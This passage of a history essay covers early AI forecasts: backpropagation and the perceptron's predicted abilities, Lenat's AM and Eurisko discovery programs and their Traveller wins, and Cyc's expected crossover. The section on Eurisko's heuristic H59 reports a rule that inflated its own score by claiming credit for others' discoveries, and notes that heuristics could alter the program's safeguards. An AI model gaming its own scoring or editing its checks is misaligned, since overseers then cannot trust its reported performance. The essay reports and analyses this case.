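δⱼ = oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) Σ δₖwₖⱼ

where δₖ is the error signal of a unit k that j feeds into, wₖⱼ is the weight between them, and the sum runs over all such units. If j has an output of 0.6 and feeds one unit with an error signal of 0.1 through a weight of 0.5, its own signal is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.012. The weights leading into j then change in proportion to that number, and the same calculation carries the error back through any further layers. This is backpropagation, and it gave the middle of the network the guidance it had lacked.

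The method was arguably available earlier. Control engineers had used similar mathematics in the 1960s. Paul Werbos developed a version for his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and, by his own account, had shown the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, but Minsky was not interested. Papert said in 1988 that the new demonstrations ran on small computers and that people could have done them in 1970 "with ease". If he was right, the long pause was due as much to a missing idea, and to how few people were looking for it, as to weak hardware.

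Excitement about neural networks returned quickly. A meeting in Utah drew 160 people in 1986, and one in San Diego drew 1,500 the following year. The main exhibit was NETtalk, a simulated network of 300 units that learned to pronounce English. Its creator, Terrence Sejnowski, played audiences a recording of its babble gradually turning into words, and introduced the network as a computer that had "taught itself" overnight. But it had learned from a correct transcription of every sound, so this was again learning with a teacher.

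A 1988 DARPA study projected that within five years neural networks could approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system, and proposed spending $390 million over eight years. Jasper Lupo, who sponsored the study, called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". DARPA approved $33 million. By 1993, networks had not come close to the complexity of a bee's nervous system, which has about a million neurons. The networks then in use had a few thousand units at most.

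Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, made a better forecast and was more candid about its basis. He said the belief was that large networks would do well on large problems even though small ones did little on small problems, and that the theory was "not good enough to support that statement". Papert raised the same problem when he warned that the whole revival might rest on quicksand, since all its examples were toys. Neither had evidence about large networks, because nobody could yet build one. Fields's forecast was confirmed more than twenty years later.

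### The 1958 list in 2026

The list had no deadlines, so the delays below are counted from 1958. The year given for each task is that of a well-known neural network that performed it well, and a different scorer might move most of these years by a few.

| Forecast | Neural networks could do it by | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Read handwriting | About 1989 for digits, about 2009 for longhand | 31 to 51 |
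| See, in the sense of naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 54 |
| Respond to spoken commands | About 2012 | 54 |
| Recognise people | 2014 | 56 |
| Translate speech | About 2016 | 58 |
| Walk | About 2019 | 61 |
| Write | 2020 | 62 |
| Talk, in the sense of open conversation | 2022 | 64 |
| Reproduce itself | Not yet | 68 so far |
| Be conscious | No agreed test | Cannot be scored |

"Reproduce itself" here means building another machine, as in von Neumann's design. Copying a file would have satisfied a looser reading decades ago.

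Some abilities came sooner through other methods. Machines were reading print in the 1970s and taking dictation in the 1990s with techniques that owed little to Rosenblatt, and robots walked under hand-designed control long before they learned to walk. By 1965, airliners were landing automatically with passengers aboard, without perceptrons and earlier than Rosenblatt seems to have expected.

The lack of a method for training several layers explains only part of the delay, since one existed by 1986 and most of the list came a quarter of a century later. Computation and data were also missing. Each weight in the Mark I was a dial turned by a motor, and 512 of them filled a room. Rosenblatt knew that this was impractical for large machines, and wrote in 1958 that the cost of a unit had to fall to a few hundredths of its current level. It had to fall much further for AlexNet, the network behind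 the 2012 entry, which had about 60 million weights. AlexNet also learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, whereas Rosenblatt had expected 100 to 200 examples of a square to be enough. Smithsonian magazine credits the change to graphics chips from the computer games industry and to the internet, which no one in 1958 could have planned for.

### Whether Rosenblatt was right

Rosenblatt bet that a loosely specified network could acquire abilities through training, while most of his rivals specified what a machine should do and then designed a program to do it. He was clearly right about the method. The systems that now see, translate and converse, including language models trained on text, acquired those abilities by adjusting weights. His case is nearly the reverse of that of Lenat, who foresaw an ability but misjudged where it would come from.

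Apart from his bet on method, Rosenblatt's predictions fared badly. He was wrong about the scale, and if "two years or ten years" was his estimate for a machine that could handle speech and faces, he was wrong about that by more than four decades. The machine he described was also a dead end, since later networks had to replace its random, fixed wiring. His boldest claim, that the perceptron would organise its world without any human training, failed in the form he gave it. Later networks did learn a great deal from unlabelled data, but still under human direction.

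It would also have been hard to tell in advance which part of the forecast to trust. Someone who dismissed neural networks because of the stalled projects of 1965 would have seemed right about training several layers for about twenty years, and about machine vision for nearly fifty.

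## AM and Eurisko, the programs that ran out of discoveries

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, completed AM (Automated Mathematician), a program that looked for mathematical ideas worth studying. AM chose its own tasks, unlike the perceptron, which could learn only the tasks that people set it. It belonged to the symbolic approach that had displaced neural networks.

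### How AM worked

Lenat described AM in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* in 1977. The program started with 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, and about 250 heuristics, but no concept of number or proof. Each concept was a record with slots for properties such as its definition, known examples, generalisations and a score for its worth. Most slots were blank at first. A definition was a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept.

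AM spent its time filling in the blanks, and it did so in a loop:

1. Take the top task from the agenda, a list of tasks such as "fill in examples of union". A task's rating depends on how many reasons there are for doing it and how strong they are.
2. Collect the heuristics attached to the concept and to every more general concept. A rule about operations, for example, also applies to union.
3. Apply each heuristic whose conditions hold. It can fill in a slot, define a new concept or add a task to the agenda.
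4. Stop when the task's time or memory runs out, and return to step 1. Higher-rated tasks get more of both.

One of AM's heuristics was to generalise any test that rarely succeeds. When AM compared 242 random pairs of lists, the lists were equal in only two pairs, so the heuristic added a task to generalise list equality, rated 240 / 2 = 120. That task led to the idea of two lists having the same length, which is a step towards numbers. When Lenat removed equality from the starting concepts, AM no longer discovered cardinality, the size of a set.

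### From divisors to prime numbers

AM derived addition from operations on sets, multiplication from addition, and divisors from multiplication. It then applied another heuristic, that if an operation sometimes gives an extreme result, the inputs that produce this result are worth studying. Very small sets count as extreme, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors.

| Number of divisors | Examples found | What AM did |
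|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Conjectured that there are no such numbers |
| 1 | 1 | Conjectured that 1 is the only such number |
| 2 | 24 | Found no obvious pattern, but defined a new concept |
| 3 | 11 | Found that all were perfect squares, and defined a new concept |

The numbers with two divisors are the primes, but at this point AM had little reason to single them out. That changed when it examined the numbers with three divisors, such as 49, which is divisible by 1, 7 and 49. AM took their square roots, found that the roots all seemed to have exactly two divisors, and raised the worth it assigned to both concepts. It found the pattern by checking examples and did not try to prove it.

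AM's name for the primes was "Numbers-with-2-divisors". Lenat, who watched the runs, recognised familiar ideas and gave them their usual names. In a one-hour run, AM carried out 200 tasks and roughly tripled its number of concepts, adding some 230. Lenat judged half of the new concepts to be "losers" and half of the rest to be marginal, which leaves just under 60 good ones. AM also gave the losers low scores. But Lenat already knew what mathematicians value when he drew up the list of successes, which includes the unique factorisation of numbers into primes and Goldbach's conjecture.

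### The arithmetic of exhaustion

As AM ran, its new concepts moved further from the original ones, and its heuristics helped less. AM had defined addition through union, so when it studied primes that add up to another prime, it had to rely on heuristics about unions. Under one of these, a union was interesting if it had properties that neither of its parts had. For primes, this meant looking for a prime sum with properties that neither of the two smaller primes had, and AM found none. A student would first notice that one of the two primes must be 2, since two odd numbers have an even sum.

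Lenat (1980) reported in *The Nature of Heuristics* that AM's share of useless definitions rose sharply as it went deeper into number theory. For example, it defined numbers that are both odd and even. When Lenat gave it concepts from plane geometry, it had some early successes and then stalled.

Lenat had a numerical explanation as well. In 1980 he wrote that each discovery relied on over 30 heuristics, and that almost every heuristic took part in dozens of discoveries. He later put both figures at about 24. Suppose that N heuristics produce D discoveries, that each discovery draws on h heuristics and that each heuristic serves d discoveries. Counting the uses of heuristics in both ways gives

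N × d = D × h

If d and h are both 24, then D = N, so 250 heuristics produce about 250 discoveries. AM added about 230 concepts, which is close to this number, but only if the losers count as discoveries.

The equation predicts exhaustion only when combined with a further claim, that a heuristic is used up after about two dozen discoveries. Lenat's evidence for this claim was AM's decline in number theory and geometry. The equation itself is true at every moment of any run, and d would keep rising for as long as the heuristics remained useful.

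AM's growth factor depends on whether one counts concepts or heuristics. AM seemed to be growing fast in concepts, since 115 of them led to twice as many new ones within an hour. But its growth factor in heuristics was zero, because no heuristic ever led to another. If each heuristic can produce only a limited number of discoveries, the supply of heuristics caps the total, and the growing list of concepts shows only how quickly AM was using up the heuristics Lenat had given it.

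### Letting the program write heuristics

Lenat's remedy was a program that would discover heuristics too. He conceived Eurisko in 1976, and *EURISKO* (1983) explained why it had taken so long to work. At first he treated heuristics as one more kind of concept and applied AM's methods to them, with terrible results.

Lenat learned from this failure why AM had succeeded. AM made new concepts by altering short Lisp programs, and many useful mathematical ideas happen to be short programs in Lisp. Its definition of a set of sets, for instance, was two or three lines long, and replacing "set" with "list" gave a list of lists. But many heuristics had conditions or actions that took over a page of Lisp, and a blind change to a long program usually breaks it. He therefore divided each heuristic into many small slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Changes to these pieces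 then began to produce useful heuristics.

In one case, Eurisko had often used a heuristic called H12 successfully, so another heuristic proposed generalising it. Eurisko made a copy with "or" in place of "and" in a preliminary test of relevance. The copy passed this test much more often than H12 but was relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

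### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko became famous for winning at Traveller, a science-fiction war game. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how players met in San Mateo, California, on the July 4 weekend of 1981 to choose a national champion. Each had designed a fleet on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. Nobody connected with Eurisko had ever played the game. Lenat typed in 146 concepts to represent its rules, and timestamps on two of them show that he was still adding concepts on June 4.

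Eurisko began with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, changed it at random and simulated battles between the different versions. After each battle it compared the two fleets and proposed rules that would have favoured the winner. It tested these rules on earlier battles and used those that held up to guide further changes. One of the rules was to choose values that are nearly, but not quite, extreme.

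Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships out of a permitted 100. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, while the typical opponent brought about 20 large ships. The first exchange of fire usually destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the enemy's, which left 81 against 15. By the fifth exchange the enemy had none. The fleet also included a tiny ship that the enemy could not hit, a design Eurisko derived from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat was one side's only survivor.

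Eurisko's fleet won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a new fleet of mostly fast ships with no armour. Many of its earlier designs had become illegal or useless, but most of its general rules about the game still worked. According to an account by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox on the forum LessWrong, the organisers then said they would cancel the competition if Lenat entered again, and he agreed not to.

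By the time of the 1983 paper, Eurisko had used 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. Lenat reviewed its work about every 12 hours of that time, roughly a hundred times in all, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won alone. Eurisko produced all the unusual designs, while Lenat recognised the value of some that it had undervalued and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. Because he contributed at every review, the victories do not show how well Eurisko could keep making discoveries unaided.

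The game also gave Eurisko an excellent verifier, because the game's rules determined exactly which fleet would do better. A design did not have to make sense outside the game. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship could fight on as before.

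### The rule that took credit

Eurisko had no such verifier for its own heuristics. It scored them itself, and the heuristics could alter the records used to calculate those scores. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of a possible 1,000. Lenat was excited but could not see what H59 did so well. He eventually found that whenever a new conjecture received a high score, H59 added its own name to the list of the conjecture's discoverers.

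This result could arise without any part of Eurisko aiming at it, because the program favoured heuristics with high scores, and taking credit for other heuristics' work was an easy way to get one. It was also hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards Lenat added. He finally made a small part of the code impossible for the rest of the system to change.

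Another heuristic was that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should delete them. Fortunately, this heuristic was one of the first Eurisko deleted.

Eurisko could also change its control code, the part that decides what to work on and how. A program needs this ability to improve its own design, but according to Lenat the changes always caused bugs. When Eurisko replaced a common test in its code with a faster one, most of the replacements were errors, but a few were improvements.

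### Why Eurisko also stalled

Lenat started Eurisko's work in mathematics with about 200 concepts and 50 heuristics, which covered most of what AM's heuristics had done. In roughly 500 hours, Eurisko examined another thousand concepts and kept 200 as interesting. Only 11 of these were valuable new heuristics, or about 0.22 for each of the original 50. If each new generation of heuristics had produced others at the same rate, the total would have levelled off at 50 / (1 − 0.22), or about 64.

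This is only a rough estimate of the growth factor. A longer run might have found more heuristics, but Eurisko also had general heuristics from outside mathematics, and counting them would lower the figure. Lenat himself reported that Eurisko had found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. In Traveller, too, its list of tasks shrank over several days as it ran out of things to try. Writing its own heuristics had apparently raised the growth factor above AM's zero, but left it well below 1.

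### The dispute over AM

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) questioned whether AM had worked as Lenat said. They used it as an example of an impressive program whose techniques were too obscure for others to build on. Lenat had described the heuristics in English without publishing the code, and some descriptions were vague. For example, he described a certain kind of conjecture as interesting if it is "frequently used", without specifying how frequently. Ritchie and Hanna also doubted that the control loop was as simple as he had claimed. The objection was serious because Lenat credited AM's discoveries to its heuristics. If unpublished code was responsible for many of them, his arithmetic left out part of what he had put into the program.

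Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They admitted that Lenat should have provided the code, and blamed some of the inconsistencies on his changing the program while he wrote his thesis. Lenat maintained that the loop was simple and the complications were in the rules. He also acknowledged that he had often coded several rules together, so AM had in a sense about 150 rules, some of them very large, rather than the 243 he had listed.

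In their reply, Lenat and Brown mainly argued that AM had depended on the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. They also conceded that seemingly simple functions, such as the one that judged whether two concepts were similar, contained a good deal of knowledge about the subject. That concession partly supports the critics, because it means that some of AM's ability came from choices Lenat had not listed as heuristics.

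Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, considered AM a success but also a "methodological failure of AI", because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. Lenat had described some experiments of his own in the 1977 paper. AM made mostly the same discoveries when all its concepts began with the same worth, and it was only about three times slower when it chose at random from the top 20 tasks. These results show that AM did not need finely tuned scores, but they do not separate the contribution of the heuristics from that of Lisp.

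Kenneth Haase, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a new discovery program, Cyrano, based on an analysis of how AM had actually performed. He concluded that such programs need "closure", meaning that the process that forms new concepts must be able to use those concepts as inputs. Without closure, no discovery can lead to another, and the growth factor is zero. Closure alone is not enough, since Eurisko could apply its heuristics to the heuristics it had written and still ran out of discoveries.

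The fate of the original code was unclear until after Lenat's death in August 2023. The announcement *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* then reported that people had found both programs in public archives. Researchers can now compare AM's Lisp code with the published rules, as Ritchie and Hanna had wanted. Eurisko is harder to study because it was not obvious which files belonged to it. The version Lenat kept running at Xerox is also probably lost. Even a complete copy would not reproduce Lenat's regular reviews, which shaped the Traveller fleets.

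### What the programs lacked

Lenat concluded that Eurisko lacked common knowledge. He thought people do not run out of ideas in the same way because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of ordinary facts. A doctor, for example, can think of surrounding an infection as an army surrounds an enemy. Alex_Altair and colleagues point out that Eurisko needed many new concepts and heuristics for every subject. Lenat therefore began work on Cyc in 1984, to enter common knowledge by hand.

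Lenat had inferred from the programs' failures that Eurisko needed common knowledge, but those failures have other possible explanations. He acknowledged the general problem in 1983, when he called his account of why the programs had worked and stalled "admittedly circular" because he had derived its principles from the same cases. Eurisko's success in Traveller is some evidence against his inference. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense had helped it there by leaving it with few preconceptions about good fleets. The human players had plenty of common sense, and most of them brought similar fleets and lost.

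Lenat also suggested that Eurisko found no powerful heuristics in mathematics because great minds had already searched the subject thoroughly. This may explain why neither program found much that was new to mathematicians, but it doesn't explain why AM stalled when it still had plenty to rediscover, including basic ideas such as the remainder and the greatest common divisor.

The problem may instead have been how the programs represented what they knew. AM's early definitions were a couple of lines long, but later ones grew to half a page, and simple changes to them produced fewer useful results. With more computing time, AM could have tried more changes, but a shrinking share of them would have worked. Adding everyday facts would not have shortened the definitions, though a better vocabulary might have. Lenat had already seen Eurisko's attempts to write heuristics start to succeed when the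 code was in shorter pieces.

Another explanation is the lack of a good verifier. Lenat considered fleet design and the design of three-dimensional computer chips to be Eurisko's most successful areas. In both, the program could work out what a design would do, and in chip design it had help from an expert, James Gibbons of Stanford. Only about one in 500 plausible chip devices was interesting, so a search like this depends on fast, reliable tests. Eurisko had no comparable test for a new heuristic, whose value might become clear only after it had guided many discoveries. With common knowledge, Eurisko might have found more heuristics to try, but it would still have needed a way to tell the good ones from rules like H59.

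## Cyc and the crossover expected in 1994

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to supply the common knowledge he thought Eurisko lacked. He left Stanford for Austin, Texas, where a research consortium of American companies paid him and a growing staff to type in facts that everyone knows. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) gives as examples that water is wet, that every person has a mother, and that people who die stay dead. The project became a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. By about 2022 Cyc held some 30 million assertions and had taken about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, two-thirds of the labor Turing estimated for programming an adult mind by hand.

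Lenat meant hand entry to be temporary. He expected Cyc, once it knew enough, to reach a crossover, the point at which a knowledge base takes less effort to expand through its own learning than by hand. He published his reasons, the size Cyc would need and the date he expected the crossover, so each can be checked.

### Why knowledge should speed up learning

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 paper by Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, begins with two claims about performance. One is the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a program does a complex task well mainly because it knows a lot about that task, not because it has a clever method of reasoning. The main evidence was Dendral, a program Feigenbaum had helped build to work out the structure of molecules. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, there are almost 43 million ways to connect the atoms. Rules about chemical bonds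 cut these to about 15 million, and further chemical knowledge to about 1 million. Rules for interpreting one more laboratory measurement left a single structure.

According to the Breadth Hypothesis, a program also needs general knowledge to fall back on and knowledge of distant fields to draw analogies from when it encounters something unexpected. Without such knowledge, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose a ten-year-old car with reddish spots as having measles.

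Lenat and Feigenbaum connected both claims to learning by treating it as another task that requires knowledge. In their view, people learn at the edge of what they already know, by finding something familiar that resembles the new thing and remembering the differences. The more a program knows, the more often it has a good starting point.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described how facts would become easier to add as the knowledge base grew. Someone entering Britannia metal, an alloy, would copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differed. A close match is usually available in a program with hundreds of thousands of entries, but seldom in one with a few hundred. Later, Cyc itself would suggest which entry to copy and do some of the editing. For example, Cyc might contain the fact that medicine resembles warfare and a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy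 from within. It could then draft a medical version of the rule by replacing the military terms with medical ones.

Cyc was then supposed to learn by reading. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, illustrated the difficulty with a sentence about Mary, who pours water into a kettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her teacup. Japanese has separate words for cold and hot water, so a translator has to know that a whistling kettle means the water is hot. A program needs common knowledge to read, but it also needs to read to acquire that knowledge without extensive manual work. Lenat's solution was to enter enough knowledge by hand to get reading started, which he called priming the pump.

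Lenat and Feigenbaum sketched a graph of how fast a program could learn by each method, depending on how much it already knew. Hand entry stayed roughly level, while reading began near zero and climbed. Learning by discovery climbed as well, and would take over once nothing remained to read. They gave no equations, but the simplest version of the curves for hand entry and reading is

dK/dt = h + rK

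Here K is the number of facts in the knowledge base, h is the number that people enter per year, and r is the number of new facts per year that each existing fact enables the program to read. The crossover comes when rK equals h. A program that starts with no facts reaches it after (ln 2) / r years, so a crossover after ten years requires r to be about 0.07. By then, reading has supplied 31% of the knowledge base, and the project would have seen facts from reading accumulate for years. But if reading contributes nothing until the knowledge base reaches some critical size, the project would get no such warning, and nobody could predict when the crossover will come without knowing that size.

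The two men saw overwhelming evidence for the Knowledge Principle and strong evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis. They claimed only a "moderate basis" for their programme of hand entry, reading and discovery, and only "suggestive evidence" that they could finish it by 2000. Dendral and other expert systems had shown that knowledge helps a program perform, but the forecast of a crossover depended on the less certain claim that knowledge would also help a program learn.

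### A fact and an inference

The first encyclopaedia article to which Lenat's team applied its method was about coke, the fuel. At first Cyc stored knowledge in frames, which had slots like AM's concepts. Part of the frame for coke looked like this:

```
Coke
  basicKindOf: SolidFuelSubstances
  color: Gray
  usedAsInputTo: Smelting
  createdAsResidueIn: Coking
```

The team then wrote down what the article took for granted. The article did not explain why anyone would use up coke to turn ore into metal, because readers know that metal is worth more. More generally, people run industrial processes when the products are worth more than the inputs, a fact that also helps in understanding articles about cheese or paper.

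Lenat and colleagues gave an example of the inferences they wanted. A doctor adds a rule that relies on what a patient says in an interview, and to explain it enters only the fact that asking in an interview is a kind of querying. Querying is a kind of communicating, which works only if the listener can understand the message and the speaker wants to convey it. It also involves remembering, which has to be accurate. By negating these conditions, Cyc lists six ways the doctor's rule could fail, such as the patient misunderstanding the question, forgetting the answer, or preferring not to tell the truth.

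Frames turned out to be awkward for many ordinary statements. A slot links two things, so it cannot easily express that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, or that one country believes another wanted something. Around 1990 the team therefore rewrote the knowledge base in a language of formal logic. Without the marks that Cyc puts before each name, a fact and a rule in that language look like this:

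```
(isa Manitoba CanadianProvince)

(implies (isa ?X CanadianProvince)
         (geopoliticalSubdivision Canada ?X))
```

Cyc puts Manitoba in place of ?X and concludes:

```
(geopoliticalSubdivision Canada Manitoba)
```

Most assertions hold only by default and within a stated context, so the knowledge base can contain both "Dracula is a vampire" and "vampires do not exist".

By 1995, people had entered about a million assertions, and Cyc had stored millions more from inferences like the one about Manitoba. But these inferences only spelled out what the existing assertions already implied. To learn anything that did not follow from what people had entered, Cyc was supposed to read.

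### The forecasts and what happened

The 1985 plan had two phases. The team would first encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopaedia, chosen to differ as much as possible. From 1988 to 1993, a larger staff would add the remaining 30,000 or so by copying and editing. Most articles were one paragraph long, and the team assumed that one person could encode a paragraph a day, so the work would take about 150 person-years.

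The plan also included an early test of the mechanism. In 1985, each article required dozens of new frames of common knowledge. Lenat's team expected the number to settle at about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles, and said it would have to rethink its approach if the number did not fall. Four years later, Lenat reported that the set of basic terms was converging and that each new fact took less and less work. He called this comforting but gave no rate to compare with the 0.1.

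| Year of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A one-volume encyclopaedia in Cyc by about 1993 | The team turned from the articles to the knowledge they leave unstated |
| 1987 | A decade of hand entry, costing $50 million and 200 person-years, then a decade of reading | By 2001 the project had used $50 million and 500 person-years, and staff were still entering facts by hand |
| 1989 | Growth from half a million entries to 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994, then crossover | About 1 million assertions in 1995, in different units, and no crossover |
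| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In 2006, about half the sentences Cyc gathered from the web were correct |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all that humanity knows by about 2011 | About 30 million assertions by 2022 |
| 2016 | General knowledge largely complete | In 2023 people still checked every addition by hand |

The entries of 1989 and the assertions of 1995 are different units, because the rewrite came between them. Even within one notation, the count is a poor measure of knowledge. Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring, using Cyc's thousand or so occupations as an example. One general assertion stated that people in one occupation are unlikely to be in another unless one is a special case of the other. Without it, staff would have needed a separate rule for each of almost 500,000 pairs. A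 better knowledge base can therefore have fewer assertions. The shortfall from 50 million to 1 million may exaggerate how far Cyc was behind, but the change of units does not explain why the crossover failed to occur, because the crossover concerned who would add the knowledge.

A better defence of Lenat is that Cyc was still too small when the date arrived. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum had estimated that an adult knows about a million concepts. One of their calculations, from Minsky, multiplied four lasting memories an hour by the 200,000 hours between birth and the age of 21 to get 800,000. They thought a program would need to know 20% to 50% of the million, because a listener who knew less would miss the point of too many analogies. In 1995 Cyc had about 100,000 concepts, or 10%. By this estimate the crossover was not yet due, so the missed date counts against Lenat's schedule but doesn't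 test his mechanism.

The size Cyc was said to need kept changing. In 1989 it was about 50 million entries. In 1991 *Scientific American* reported a break-even point of about 10 million facts, and in 1995 Lenat described the original plan as a million assertions. In a 2015 lecture, when Cyc held about 15 million, he said that the pump was 95% primed, which would put the threshold at just under 16 million. Differences in units explain some of this, but the figure went down as well as up, and nothing in the theory determined what it should be. By 2022 Cyc was almost twice the size implied by the 2015 lecture, so the defence that it was too small no longer worked unless Lenat changed the threshold again.

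In his 2001 forecast, Lenat also changed how he expected Cyc to grow. He planned to release part of it to the public and expected volunteers on the internet to add 10 million assertions in 2002 alone. His staff had taken 17 years to enter about 1.4 million. Cyc would then reach the knowledge of a typical person by 2007 and go on to read everything else. Unpaid people would enter most of the knowledge before the program took over, so Cyc could have met the 2007 target without learning anything on its own. Cycorp did release the public version, OpenCyc, but the volunteers never came in such numbers, and the company withdrew it in 2017.

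In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat said that a new company was selling Cyc partly because of its "doneness", meaning that most of what remained to add was specialised knowledge, such as that of finance or cancer. The head of the company said that staff acquired such knowledge by interviewing experts and going through the customer's documents. Builders of expert systems had used the same methods in the 1980s.

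### What an assertion cost

Lenat had defined the crossover by cost, so the cost of adding an assertion is a better test than the number of assertions. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001) and a 2002 piece in Stanford Magazine give totals for both spending and size. The latest available figures are for about 2022.

| Year | Assertions | Person-years | Cost | Average cost per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
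| 2001 | 1.4 million | 500 | $50 million | $36 |
| 2002 | 1.5 million | 600 | $60 million | $40 |
| About 2022 | 30 million | 2,000 | $200 million | $7 |

Between 2002 and 2022, Cyc gained 28.5 million assertions for $140 million, or about $4.90 each, which is about a seventh of the average cost up to 2001. Both averages overstate the cost of entering a fact because they include all of Cycorp's spending, including software and customer work.

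An outside estimate, based on figures released over the years, puts the cost per assertion at about $5 before 2010 and $0.70 after 2015. This also implies a sevenfold fall, but both costs are doubtful. The totals for 2001 and 2002 imply much more than $5. At $0.70 each, the roughly 15 million assertions that Cyc gained between 2015 and 2022 would have cost about $10 million. At the project's usual $100,000 per person-year, that would pay about 15 people for seven years, but Cycorp had at least 50 employees. The fall in cost is therefore more certain than its size or timing.

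One explanation is the one Lenat predicted, that a larger knowledge base offers closer matches to copy, catches more mistakes and already contains most of the terms a new assertion needs. Cycorp's work for the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, gives this some support. Doctors there used Cyc to search patient records with questions in restricted English. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had required about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the questions were already in the knowledge base. If so, the general knowledge was useful in a field nobody had designed it for. However, the figures come from the company, and they concern answering questions rather than learning.

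The other explanation is that the later assertions were easier to write. Much of the growth after 2015 probably came from commercial contracts, and a bank's written procedures are simpler to formalise than the unwritten difference between a statue and a lump of bronze. Around 1990 Lenat's team estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including discussion and testing. In a database on terrorism that Cycorp finished in 2008, an analyst with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour by filling in forms, about 130 times as fast. A shift from general rules to facts about named groups and dates could therefore produce a sevenfold fall even if no kind of assertion became easier to write.

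Separating the explanations would require knowing what the same kind of assertion cost in different years, which Cycorp did not publish. But even the interpretation most favourable to Lenat falls short of a self-sustaining process. Suppose the whole fall in cost came from Cyc's own learning, so that every assertion people paid for led to six more at no cost. Each assertion they entered would then yield seven in total, which means a growth factor of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. Because this is below 1, Cyc's growth would still have died away without its staff, even though it made them far more productive.

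### Learning to read

Cycorp tried to make Cyc learn from text. In 1994 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha reported that Cyc could work out the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. When Cyc knew all the names in a sentence, it could usually also translate the sentence into its own language about as well as the staff could. This was promising in the year of the expected crossover, but working out grammar was the easier part of learning from text.

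By 2006 the company had a system that turned gaps in Cyc's knowledge into web searches. It translated the sentences it found and used the knowledge base to reject implausible answers. Human reviewers judged about half of the resulting assertions correct. The knowledge base helped verify answers, as Lenat had predicted, but not well enough for the system to run unsupervised. When half of what a program accepts is wrong, each correct fact has to lead it to accept more than two new assertions to keep the growth factor above 1.

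Even an accuracy of 50% could still have saved money if people checked the results. A reviewer would have had to check two assertions to find a correct one. If each check took five minutes, a correct assertion would have taken ten minutes, compared with 80 for a hand-written rule. Lenat's crossover may therefore have arrived for simple facts, such as who founded an organisation, for which the web is a good source. But Cyc's staff had spent most of their time on knowledge that writers assume everyone has, and the web is a poor source of that. The English sentences that Cycorp published as examples of successful translation were also very plain, such as "Bill Clinton sleeps."

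In 2009 university researchers used Wikipedia to enlarge the common-sense knowledge in a research version of Cyc by about 30%. Their program proposed additions using fairly simple methods, such as matching patterns in the text, and Cyc rejected those that contradicted its existing knowledge. That knowledge helped produce a substantial gain, but the process would have been self-sustaining only if the additions had also made the next import easier.

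### The objections

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, reviewed a longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper in 1991. He objected that they had gone straight from broad intuitions to a detailed plan without working out the ideas in between, such as how a symbol gets its meaning from the way a system uses it. Lenat usually answered theoretical objections with what he and Feigenbaum called the Empirical Inquiry Hypothesis, which held that people understand intelligence so poorly that the best course is to build large programs and learn from the surprises. They thought that deciding in advance how much a program needed to know, or how to represent it, would only delay those surprises.

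That is a reasonable answer as long as others can see the results. The 1985 paper met this standard because it described what failure would look like at each stage. But Cycorp published little about how well Cyc worked. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to Lenat's aims, wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. In a 1998 Pentagon test, about a dozen systems had to answer strategic questions about 300 pages of technical material. Cyc did well and, according to the company, scored more than all the others combined. The result supports the Knowledge Principle, but engineers had prepared the material for each system, so the test did not measure learning.

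In 1987 John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop and long argued that programs need common sense, raised a more specific problem. He imagined a program with one frame for horses and another for children's birthday parties, but no knowledge connecting them. If someone suggests bringing a horse to the party to give rides, the program has to work out whether the horse suits the children's ages, whether the others should watch while one child rides, and what to do about children who are afraid. McCarthy thought this clearly required logic or something equivalent. He also asked whether such programs would need rewriting every five years as their builders met new kinds of knowledge.

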